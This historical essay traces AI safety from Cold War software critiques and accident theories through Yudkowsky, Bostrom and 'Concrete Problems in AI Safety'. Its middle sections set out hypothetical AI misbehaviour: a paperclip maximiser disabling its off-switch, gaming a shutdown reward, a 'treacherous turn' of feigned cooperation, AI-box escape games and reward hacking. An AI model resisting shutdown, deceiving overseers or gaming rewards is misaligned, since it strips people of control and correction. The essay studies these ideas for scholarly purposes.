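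CPSR's main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. David Parnas, a leading authority on software design, joined a government panel on the computing it would need, at $1,000 a day. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in a set of short essays. He had done a good deal of military work and did not object to it, but he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. Designers could not know exactly what the targets and decoys would look like, since the enemy would choose them. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was used in a war. People usually make large programs reliable by correcting the errors that use exposes, but a battle would be over too quickly for programmers to do that.

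The panel that Parnas had left replied at the end of 1985. Its members agreed that nobody could trust a single, tightly coordinated program, but thought that many battle stations working almost independently could do the job, because one could fail without disabling the others. This addresses the worry that a single error would bring down the whole shield, but it doesn't resolve Parnas's point about testing, since the stations might share the same mistaken assumption about the enemy. The Patriot later illustrated the problem on a small scale. GAO found that the army modified its software six times during the Gulf War, and that each change took at least one to two hours to install. The army could use what it learned from one Scud attack to prepare for the next, but a shield against a full nuclear attack would have to work the first time.

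Parnas argued the case publicly at MIT in October 1985, where Weizenbaum supported him and two members of the panel opposed them. After the Cold War, CPSR turned mainly to privacy and civil liberties, and it dissolved in 2013. Its interests passed to people who study the effects of computers on society, not to those who later founded AI safety.

### Theories of accidents

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used industrial control rooms to explain how automated systems can fail. She observed that engineers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that seldom fails, which people do badly for long periods. When it does fail, the operator has to take over with skills that have faded through lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most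 successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

Her account fits the operator at Tyler, and it can also explain why the officers at the command posts judged correctly under pressure, because they had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate signals that might have been a threat to North America. But Therac-25 operators also saw plenty of alarms, and learned to ignore them. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The more important difference was in what the officers and the operator at Tyler could check, since a human in the loop is a safeguard only with an independent source of information. The officers could compare NORAD's messages with signals that came straight from the sensors. The operator at Tyler sat outside a shielded room with only the faulty machine's own reading, because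 the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken that day.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he named two properties that together make a system dangerous. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly on the one before, so there is no time to stop. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no single failure explains. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

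In June 1980, for example, messages that NORAD sent to check that its lines worked caused a false warning of an attack, and the search for the fault caused another. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had organised the system badly.

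Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic about preventing accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, whose staff do dangerous work every day with few disasters. The group credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. GAO likewise judged that the November and June failures at NORAD were preventable. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that has not failed yet may still fail later. The Therac-25 and Patriot failures are reasons not to apply it too broadly. A type of lock that AECL already used would have prevented deaths from the Therac-25, and an order to restart the Patriot every few hours would also have prevented deaths. Perrow could reply that these were not normal accidents in his sense, since he distinguished failures of a component from failures caused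 by many components interacting.

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who became a professor of aeronautics at MIT, agreed with Perrow that accidents arise from whole systems but not that people must accept them. She treats safety as a problem of control. In the model that she published in 2004 and developed in a later book, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce the limits on its behaviour that safety requires, and this can happen even if every part works as its designers intended. The system is a hierarchy. Each level sets limits on the level below and relies on feedback to learn whether they hold. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of the thing it controls, and can do harm when the picture is wrong. For the Therac-25, the hierarchy ran as follows, starting from the bottom:

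- The software controlled the beam and the turntable. It relied on switches that registered the turntable's position and on chambers that measured the dose. The overdose at Tyler was beyond the range the chambers could measure, so the display showed 6 units out of 202.
- The operator controlled the software from a keyboard. Her feedback was a code number that the operator's manual did not explain, and her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.
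- The hospital decided whether to keep using the machine. Its staff could examine their own patients' injuries but did not hear about accidents elsewhere, except through personal contacts.
- AECL controlled the design and the instructions. It received complaints and a lawsuit, but had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents.
- The FDA could order changes. It had let the machine onto the market on the manufacturer's notice that it was substantially equivalent to existing products. Manufacturers had to report injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not. A GAO study found that the agency learned of less than 1 per cent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.
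- Congress set the FDA's powers, and in 1990 it changed the law so that hospitals had to report too.

On this account, a finding of "operator error" or "software bug" is where an investigation should begin. The hierarchy also explains why the users' group mattered. In March 1987 the hospitals, the company and the regulators from both countries met, and a Canadian official credited the meeting with producing a consensus in a day. The final repairs included a circuit that shut the beam off after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. The weakness of Leveson's method is that an investigator who looks at enough levels will find missing feedback somewhere after almost any accident. The method works better when designers use it beforehand to decide which limits a system must enforce, as engineers now mostly do.

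Leveson also separates safety from reliability. The machine at Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and that record gave people confidence in it. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's 1995 textbook, lists confusing reliability with safety among the causes of the accidents, along with the belief that software will not fail. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many engineers were still too confident in software, and that software often controlled even the remaining hardware backups.

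### Who inherited the lessons

Aerospace engineers took up this tradition most directly, and makers of cars, medical devices and industrial robots have adopted parts of it. They analyse hazards before building, keep backups independent of the main computer, and have to satisfy a regulator or a published standard. Andrus and colleagues attribute these habits to human-in-the-loop autonomy. Their thesis holds well for that field, because engineers can trace particular rules to particular accidents.

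The founders of AI safety knew some of the same history. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped start the first institute devoted to the subject, proposed in 2007 that people observe 26 September as Petrov Day. On that date in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Members of the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong, still mark the day to honour his judgement and remember how easily humanity could end. Leveson, by contrast, would ask why the Soviet system gave him so little to check the warning against.

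The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the accident literature in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the case for extinction risk to a wide public. He described the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made American share prices collapse suddenly, and warned that a program may keep following a sensible instruction after the assumptions behind it have stopped being true. But this was an aside, and neither his main argument nor Yudkowsky's depends on Perrow, Leveson or any accident. This is consistent with the complaint by Kroll and colleagues that writers on AI safety ignored earlier disasters.

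System safety eventually reached the field. In 2022, about twenty years after Yudkowsky began writing about the danger from AI, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika drew on system safety for a paper on how researchers should analyse extinction risk. Dobbe has since urged the field to adopt it more fully.

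## How did fear of extinction become a research programme?

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A year later Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how to stop a program from deleting its user's files. Both papers discussed the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid robots to harm people. But for many years the two lines of thought had little contact, and the founders of AI safety followed Vinge.

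### Vinge's prediction, and Weld and Etzioni's planner

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and said that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the worst outcome, given how people treat animals. Based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

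Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the creation of machines more intelligent than humans. Each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first. He also doubted that people could keep it confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free them. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. Vinge supported these arguments with hardware trends, an analogy with human evolution and a good deal of science fiction, but he cited no machine that had gone wrong.

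Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, invented smaller accidents. In one, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a user asks a program to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule for a program that plans its own actions:

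- A "dont-disturb" rule protects some fact about the world. If the fact is true when the program starts, it must still be true after every step. This rule outranks the user's orders.
- A "restore" rule covers tidying up, such as compressing files again after reading them. The fact needs to be true only at the end, and the rule gives way if it conflicts with the order.

Before the program adds an action to its plan, it checks whether any effect of the action would break a dont-disturb rule. Suppose the rule protects files that are not on tape, and the program could free space by deleting a research paper. It can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free space. If no safe plan exists, it should refuse the order. The program does not have to repair violations that existed before it started, which keeps the rules from contradicting one another.

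Weld and Etzioni considered giving the program a score for every state of the world and telling it to find the best plan. They decided against this because, in the worst case, the program would have to examine every possible plan. Their program instead accepted any plan that achieved the goal and obeyed the rules. It also relied on unrealistic assumptions: it knew everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else changed the world while it worked, and its actions had predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni called relaxing these assumptions the most important open problem. They also asked, but did not answer, how the safety of such agents relates to the software safety that Leveson studied.

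The two papers differ most over what society can do. Weld and Etzioni wrote that society will reject autonomous agents unless researchers find a credible way to make them safe. Vinge thought that a society which rejected them would lose to one that didn't. Weld and Etzioni's prediction depends on people learning of the harm while they can still stop it. With the Therac-25, that took almost two years, and Vinge expected the change he feared to come too fast for that.

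### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The date comes from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology written by volunteers, which uses the institute's later name. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, gives the year as 2001, perhaps because the institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after it became tax-exempt.

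The institute originally aimed to build powerful AI. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky later wrote that between 1996 and 2000 he had wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". In 1999 he imagined an open-source Manhattan Project to build one. He had assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, because a sufficiently intelligent mind would be too smart to go wrong.

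*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design a "Friendly" mind, meaning a benevolent one. Yudkowsky recalls treating this as a contingency plan in case his earlier view of morality was mistaken, and he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals, understood what they would have done, and knew he had to stop. Another essay in the series traces the break to when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, something that steers the world towards an outcome, whatever that outcome is. Intelligence of that kind need not lead a machine to human morality.

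Other accounts date the turn differently. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, say the institute began working against the risks in 2005, when it moved from the Atlanta area to California. Burden et al. think it is unclear when the change happened. The official record shows no single break. The institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 listed its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and the 2007 form still included developing a safe AI. In 2008 the institute supported OpenCog, a project led by its then director of research, Ben Goertzel, to build general AI. It adopted the theory of safe AI as its mission only in 2010, along with improving humanity's chances of surviving new technologies.

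Most likely, Yudkowsky changed his mind around 2002 and the organisation followed over the next eight years. He admits that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the years, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. But his account matters for the thesis of Andrus and colleagues, because he attributes his change of mind to a new understanding of what intelligence is and mentions no accident.

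The institute's closest thing to an experiment was a game that tested Vinge's point about imprisonment. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. He persuaded two gatekeepers to release him in 2002 and another in 2005, but later wrote that he had lost two further games. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge why the gatekeepers gave in. The games suggest that one person can sometimes argue another out of a firm intention, at least when giving in has no terrible consequences.

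### An institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute gave the subject an academic home. Campos and Schiff say that Nick Bostrom founded it in 2003, but *The Future of Humanity Institute*, a page by its original funder, the Oxford Martin School, gives 2005. So does the title of *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member who warns that it is not unbiased. The later date also fits the institute's funding. In 2005 the writer and businessman James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

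Bostrom and the Singularity Institute's members had been discussing these ideas on transhumanist mailing lists, whose readers hoped to use technology to improve human beings. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority at either institute had a background in technical AI research. In 2008 the Oxford institute surveyed people attending its conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent put the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, against 1 per cent for nuclear war. The attendees were not a random sample of experts, and they had no past cases from which to calculate either figure.

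### The argument, step by step

In 2008, the computer scientist Omohundro described how goal-seeking machines would tend to behave. Bostrom named the argument's two central claims in a 2012 paper and set out the full argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

**A capable agent maximises a goal.** In decision theory, a rational agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

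EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In Bostrom's best-known example, the utility is the number of paperclips in the world. A superintelligent machine with this goal would turn the Earth, including its people, into paperclip factories without hating anybody, because people do not appear in U.

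Almost any goal can go with high intelligence, a claim Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's early plans had assumed the opposite. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction and planning, which a machine can apply to making paperclips as well as to curing disease. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, support the thesis with a mathematical model called AIXI, which specifies a maximally intelligent agent for any reward someone writes down. They add that goals favouring human welfare are a tiny part of all possible goals. This is a weaker argument, because engineers do not choose goals at random. The thesis shows that an intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but how people build the machine determines whether it does.

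**Most goals make survival and resources useful.** Omohundro thought that goal-seeking machines would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off, and it estimates a 1 per cent chance of being switched off. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected total of 990,000 paperclips. Disabling it takes time worth 100 paperclips but removes the risk, which raises the expected total to 999,900. The machine therefore disables the switch to make more paperclips, and needs no fear of death to do so.

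An obvious repair is to make being switched off worth some number of paperclips to the machine. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute on why this is hard. If the number is 500,000, the machine still does better by disabling the switch. If it is 2,000,000, the machine does better by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its owner. Setting it at exactly 1,000,000 makes the machine indifferent, but then it has a reason to gamble. A risky plan with an even chance of producing 1,500,000 paperclips or none averages only 750,000. But if the machine can force a shutdown whenever the plan fails, the average rises to 1,250,000, which is more than the 1,000,000 it would get without gambling.

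Resistance to new goals follows from the same logic. Yampolskiy and Fox quote Bostrom and Yudkowsky's comparison to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then probably kill people, which he does not want now.

A slightly wrong goal is dangerous. Bostrom imagined a more careful owner who asks for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The machine can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps counting and turns the planet into equipment for checking. Other goals fail because they leave something out. Wiener's bottle factory had this fault, though its owner lost only money. A machine told to find a cure for cancer might experiment on people by force, and Yampolskiy and Fox describe a machine that maximises happiness by feeding electricity into people's pleasure centres.

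The argument that a machine could cause extinction, and not just ruin, also assumes that nobody else is strong enough to stop it, which Good's intelligence explosion would explain. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this online at book length in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI improving its own design might race ahead of everyone, while Hanson expected improvements to spread through the economy, as they have in the past. If Hanson is right, a machine with a bad goal is more like a criminal company, which can do great harm but faces rivals and police.

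### Does anything maximise?

People do not obviously maximise anything. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent beings known, often act from anger or sadness, so human-level intelligence does not require a utility function. Present AI systems are a harder case because engineers train many of them by maximising a reward or minimising a measure of error. But the result of a maximising process need not itself be a maximiser. For example, evolution favoured ancestors who left more offspring, yet their descendants use contraception.

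Defenders often reply that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can offer it these swaps in turn forever and collect a penny each time. A capable agent that noticed this would want to correct its preferences, and Omohundro thought that self-improving machines would therefore become more like the agents in economics textbooks. But consistency is a weak requirement. A utility function can describe almost any consistent behaviour, including that of a machine that prefers to do as it's told. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect consistent choices, but no reason to expect an agent to want unlimited paperclips.

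A better reply drops the claim about maximising. A person who is inconsistent, easily tired and satisfied with a modest income still avoids death and finds money useful. An AI system that pursues its goals fairly persistently could have similar reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. This weaker premise is much easier to believe, but it supports a weaker conclusion. An agent that sometimes seeks more resources will come into conflict with people, but it would not necessarily turn the whole planet into resources.

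Weld and Etzioni's program avoided the problem differently, by stopping at the first acceptable plan. Bostrom's example of endless counting shows that this doesn't help when an agent seeks certainty, because it always has a reason to count again. A designer could instead ask for 95 per cent confidence, and the machine would have no reason to keep counting after reaching it. But it might still choose a drastic plan, since a drastic plan also passes the test. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules would have ruled out such plans, but only if someone had thought of every fact worth protecting.

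The most influential objection came in 2012 from a prospective ally, Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) asked why builders could not make AI a "tool", like a program that suggests driving routes and leaves the choice to the driver. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that it had not answered the point in clear argumentative writing, and that the complaints about its past competence were correct. In 2009 the institute had discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. The usual reply to the tool proposal is that people will want machines that do the work as well as recommend it, and companies have since built agents out of language models for that reason. A design that leaves the choice to people may therefore be safer and still lose in the market, as Vinge had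 predicted would happen with rules.

### Society in the argument, and the bomb

Society plays a small part in the paperclip story. People appear as the owner who sets the machine's goal, as overseers who might switch it off, and finally as raw material for paperclips. Courts, unions and regulators are absent because the argument starts after the machine has become more powerful than all of them.

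Hanson was the main writer to bring law into the debate. He suggested that people should care less about what robots want than about whether they respect property, and that robots that use law to keep the peace among themselves might extend the same law to people. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that law works through punishment and the benefits of cooperation, and that a machine far more powerful than the state could evade punishment and would need nothing from people. They are right if one machine gets that far ahead. If many machines of similar strength depend on a common law, Hanson's hope is more reasonable, though powerful human groups have often kept agreements with one another while breaking them with weaker neighbours.

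Yudkowsky gave society a larger role when he asked whose goal a Friendly AI should have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that it act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together, wherever those wishes agree. The proposal takes into account that no existing moral code satisfies everyone, but it replaces politics with prediction, because the AI would work out what people would agree on and they would never have to reach an agreement themselves. Burden et al. note that it also leaves open how much agreement is enough.

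The argument most resembles earlier fears about nuclear weapons. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called the first atomic test the first human-made existential risk, because some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculation showed that it could not, but Bostrom counted the test because people at the time could not be sure. He thought the Soviet and American arsenals then created a much greater risk. His list of ways the world might end included nuclear war and a "badly programmed superintelligence", which might kill everyone while using the solar system's matter to solve a mathematical problem.

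Bostrom also argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. He therefore thought that institutions and habits formed by ordinary dangers were a poor guide. His argument is the hardest case for the thesis of Andrus and colleagues. Nuclear weapons, a past danger, did shape his thinking, but nobody had experienced the outcome he feared, and he told his readers not to wait for experience. He took from the bomb a precedent for taking a calculation seriously, and an example of rival governments building something that could destroy them both. He made little use of the evidence from Cheyenne Mountain about how the people and computers in charge of the bomb behaved.

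Yudkowsky drew on nuclear history later and more personally. He regretted that in 2001 he still equated openness with virtue because he hadn't yet read about the Manhattan Project. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had urged Enrico Fermi to keep results on the nuclear chain reaction secret, but Fermi wanted to publish. Yudkowsky came to see Szilard's side only after he had decided that AI was dangerous, so the history helped him choose a policy but was not the source of his fear.

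### The profession's answer

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, took up the question in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organizers chose the site because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA, an example of a profession managing a danger itself.

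In its interim report of August 2009, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It suggested explaining to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely, and recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected results. This research was closer to Weld and Etzioni's programme than to Vinge's, and researchers could begin it at once. But the brief report gave little of the reasoning behind the panel's confidence, so it left the argument about maximising agents largely unanswered. That December, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time.

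Some people who did expect powerful AI thought Yudkowsky was wrong to put Friendliness first. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, commented under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He argued that anyone who insisted on solving it first would therefore probably not be the first to build one, and would miss important problems by working without a concrete design. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is not a separate module, so research on it is itself AI research. Neither argument refutes the other, because Legg's was about who would build powerful AI first and Yudkowsky's was about what they would have built.

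In a 2011 conference paper, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a discipline he called "AI safety engineering". He contrasted it with machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral principles. He also wanted review boards for AI research, like those that approve medical experiments. In a later paper, he and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, complained that writers on machine ethics mostly argued over which human tradition to install, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. They argued that even a machine that could predict people's moral answers perfectly might not act on them. They wanted machines that would "provably retain" their values, however much they redesigned themselves.

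Yampolskiy and Fox offered confinement as a stopgap and worked out one version in some detail. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and does not know which to try first. The scientist can safely ask a confined superintelligence, because people devised both cures and can test them without its help. A wrong answer would waste three years. The reply needs only about one bit of information, which leaves the machine little room to hide a message. But the scheme only works for questions whose possible answers people have already found, and Yampolskiy and Fox accept that a superintelligence might still escape by a route nobody had considered, even through the electrical currents in its own hardware.

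Yampolskiy and Fox's paper mentions Weld and Etzioni once, among the many imitators and critics of Asimov. Yampolskiy and Fox took the word "engineering" from a tradition of learning from accidents, but they based their case for the new field on what a superhuman mind could do.

Muehlhauser turned the Singularity Institute towards mathematics. In November 2012 it held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, and in December it sold the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. One of its research problems concerned a machine that acts only on what it can prove safe and wants to build a better successor. To approve the successor without checking each future decision, the machine must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, Löb's theorem prevents this.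 The theorem states that a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, so the machine cannot have a general trust in reasoning as strong as its own. Researchers could work on this problem mathematically before anyone had built such a machine, but solving it would not have settled who should own the machine or decide its goals.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the arguments together in 2014 and added a reason to distrust good behaviour. A machine with a bad goal might cooperate while it was weak, to avoid being switched off, and then turn on people once it was strong enough. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If it was possible, years of safe operation would be poor evidence of safety. Leveson had drawn a similar warning from the Therac-25's early record, but she had the overdoses as evidence, while Bostrom was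 reasoning about a machine that did not exist. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden et al. think that the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed.

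## How did these worries enter machine learning?

For half a century after Wiener's article, people who worried about the purposes of machines had few capable machines to study. That changed with deep learning, in which engineers train large artificial neural networks on data. In 2012 a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest. It failed to name the object in five guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. The next year DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. An engineer chose the reward, and the program learned whatever actions earned it.

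### Puerto Rico, the letter and the money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before, brought leaders of this work together with people who feared where it would lead. They met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, without journalists, and nobody could share anyone else's remarks without permission. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers jobs, law and the arrival of human-level AI, and includes a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke at that session, and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. Horvitz, whose 2009 panel had doubted the intelligence explosion, helped organise the conference, as did Russell, Norvig and DeepMind's three founders.

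An open letter with over 70 initial signatories followed on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The full list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, as well as Weld and Etzioni, who had asked for such research 21 years earlier. The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but not extinction or superintelligence, so signing is weak evidence of fearing either. But the letter did make the subject respectable. Within days Musk, citing the agreement among leading researchers, promised $10 million for research, most of it for technical work.

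FLI announced the first grants that July. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky's GiveWell had helped to create, contributed $1,186,000. Russell received $342,727 to work on systems that learn what people want by observing them, and Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy. The programme also went beyond the fear that had inspired it, funding studies of autonomous weapons, legal liability and the effects of AI on work.

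Open Philanthropy judged that deep learning, the method that had caused the excitement, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the proposals were long and the grants modest. Dario Amodei, a deep learning researcher who had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, soon tried to fill the gap.

### The sceptics

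Many researchers thought the discussion was premature. In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview reproduced in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported that he thought unemployment was the more serious danger. On 9 March 2016, the day DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, Ng told a conference in San Francisco that he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one, according to Fortune (2016).

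Ng's forecast has held up poorly. His comparison with Mars was also weak at the time, because DeepMind was openly trying to build general AI and nobody was yet moving to Mars. His point about productive work was stronger. In 2015, a researcher who trained neural networks and took Bostrom's book seriously would have found little in it to test, and Yudkowsky's institute offered theorems about hypothetical machines.

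### A robot that cleans an office

Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley answered that point in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of AI systems. They noted that public discussion often called this subject "AI safety". They also wrote that nobody needed superintelligence to discuss it, and that extreme scenarios could lead to speculation without precision. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

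- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, and its objective leaves out vases.
- Reward hacking: if engineers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to inspect every room for hours, so the robot has to learn from rare or cheap checks. It should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, without asking about each object.
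- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its job in a factory may use cleaning materials that are too harsh for an office, or wash a pet with soap, without recognising that its experience no longer applies.

The first two problems arise when designers write down the wrong objective, and the third arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. The last two can arise even when the objective is correct.

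The older fears are easy to recognise in the list. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault as the robot that breaks the vase, because neither machine's objective gives any weight to what it destroys. Amodei and colleagues' example of reward hacking resembles Wiener's bottle factory. If a manager notices that offices using more bleach are cleaner and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot may pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

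But each problem now had an experiment that a machine learning researcher could run with existing software. To study side effects, a researcher could train a program to move a block through a room full of vases, changing the layout every time, and see whether it learned to avoid breaking them without being told to. To study oversight, the researcher could hide an Atari game's reward on all but a few occasions and see whether the program still learned to play. To study distributional shift, the researcher could train a speech recogniser on clear recordings and test whether it would give low confidence to its transcriptions of speech in a strong accent.

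The work on side effects also went beyond that of Weld and Etzioni, whom Amodei and colleagues cite. Weld and Etzioni's program protected only the facts that somebody had listed. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for disturbing the world, and showed why it is hard to write one:

- A penalty for any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist all change, including changes that other people make.
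- A penalty for any difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.
- A penalty for the amount of control the robot has, measured by information theory, would miss large effects. A button that cuts off the power to a million houses offers one choice between two options, so it counts as a single bit.

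Later researchers made some progress. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds in which a program must, for example, cross a room without changing it irreversibly. The survey also says that inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete, avoids side effects "to some degree".

Amodei and colleagues could also point to real but tiny failures. An evolutionary program meant to design a circuit for keeping time had produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer, and learning programs had won video games by exploiting glitches. These failures are closer to what Andrus and colleagues' thesis requires than anything in Bostrom's argument, but they did not start the worry. FLI funded Christiano's share of the work, he and Steinhardt had both been in Puerto Rico, and the group thanked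 Karnofsky and Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute in the acknowledgements. At least some of the group already knew the argument about superintelligence and went looking for small examples of it.

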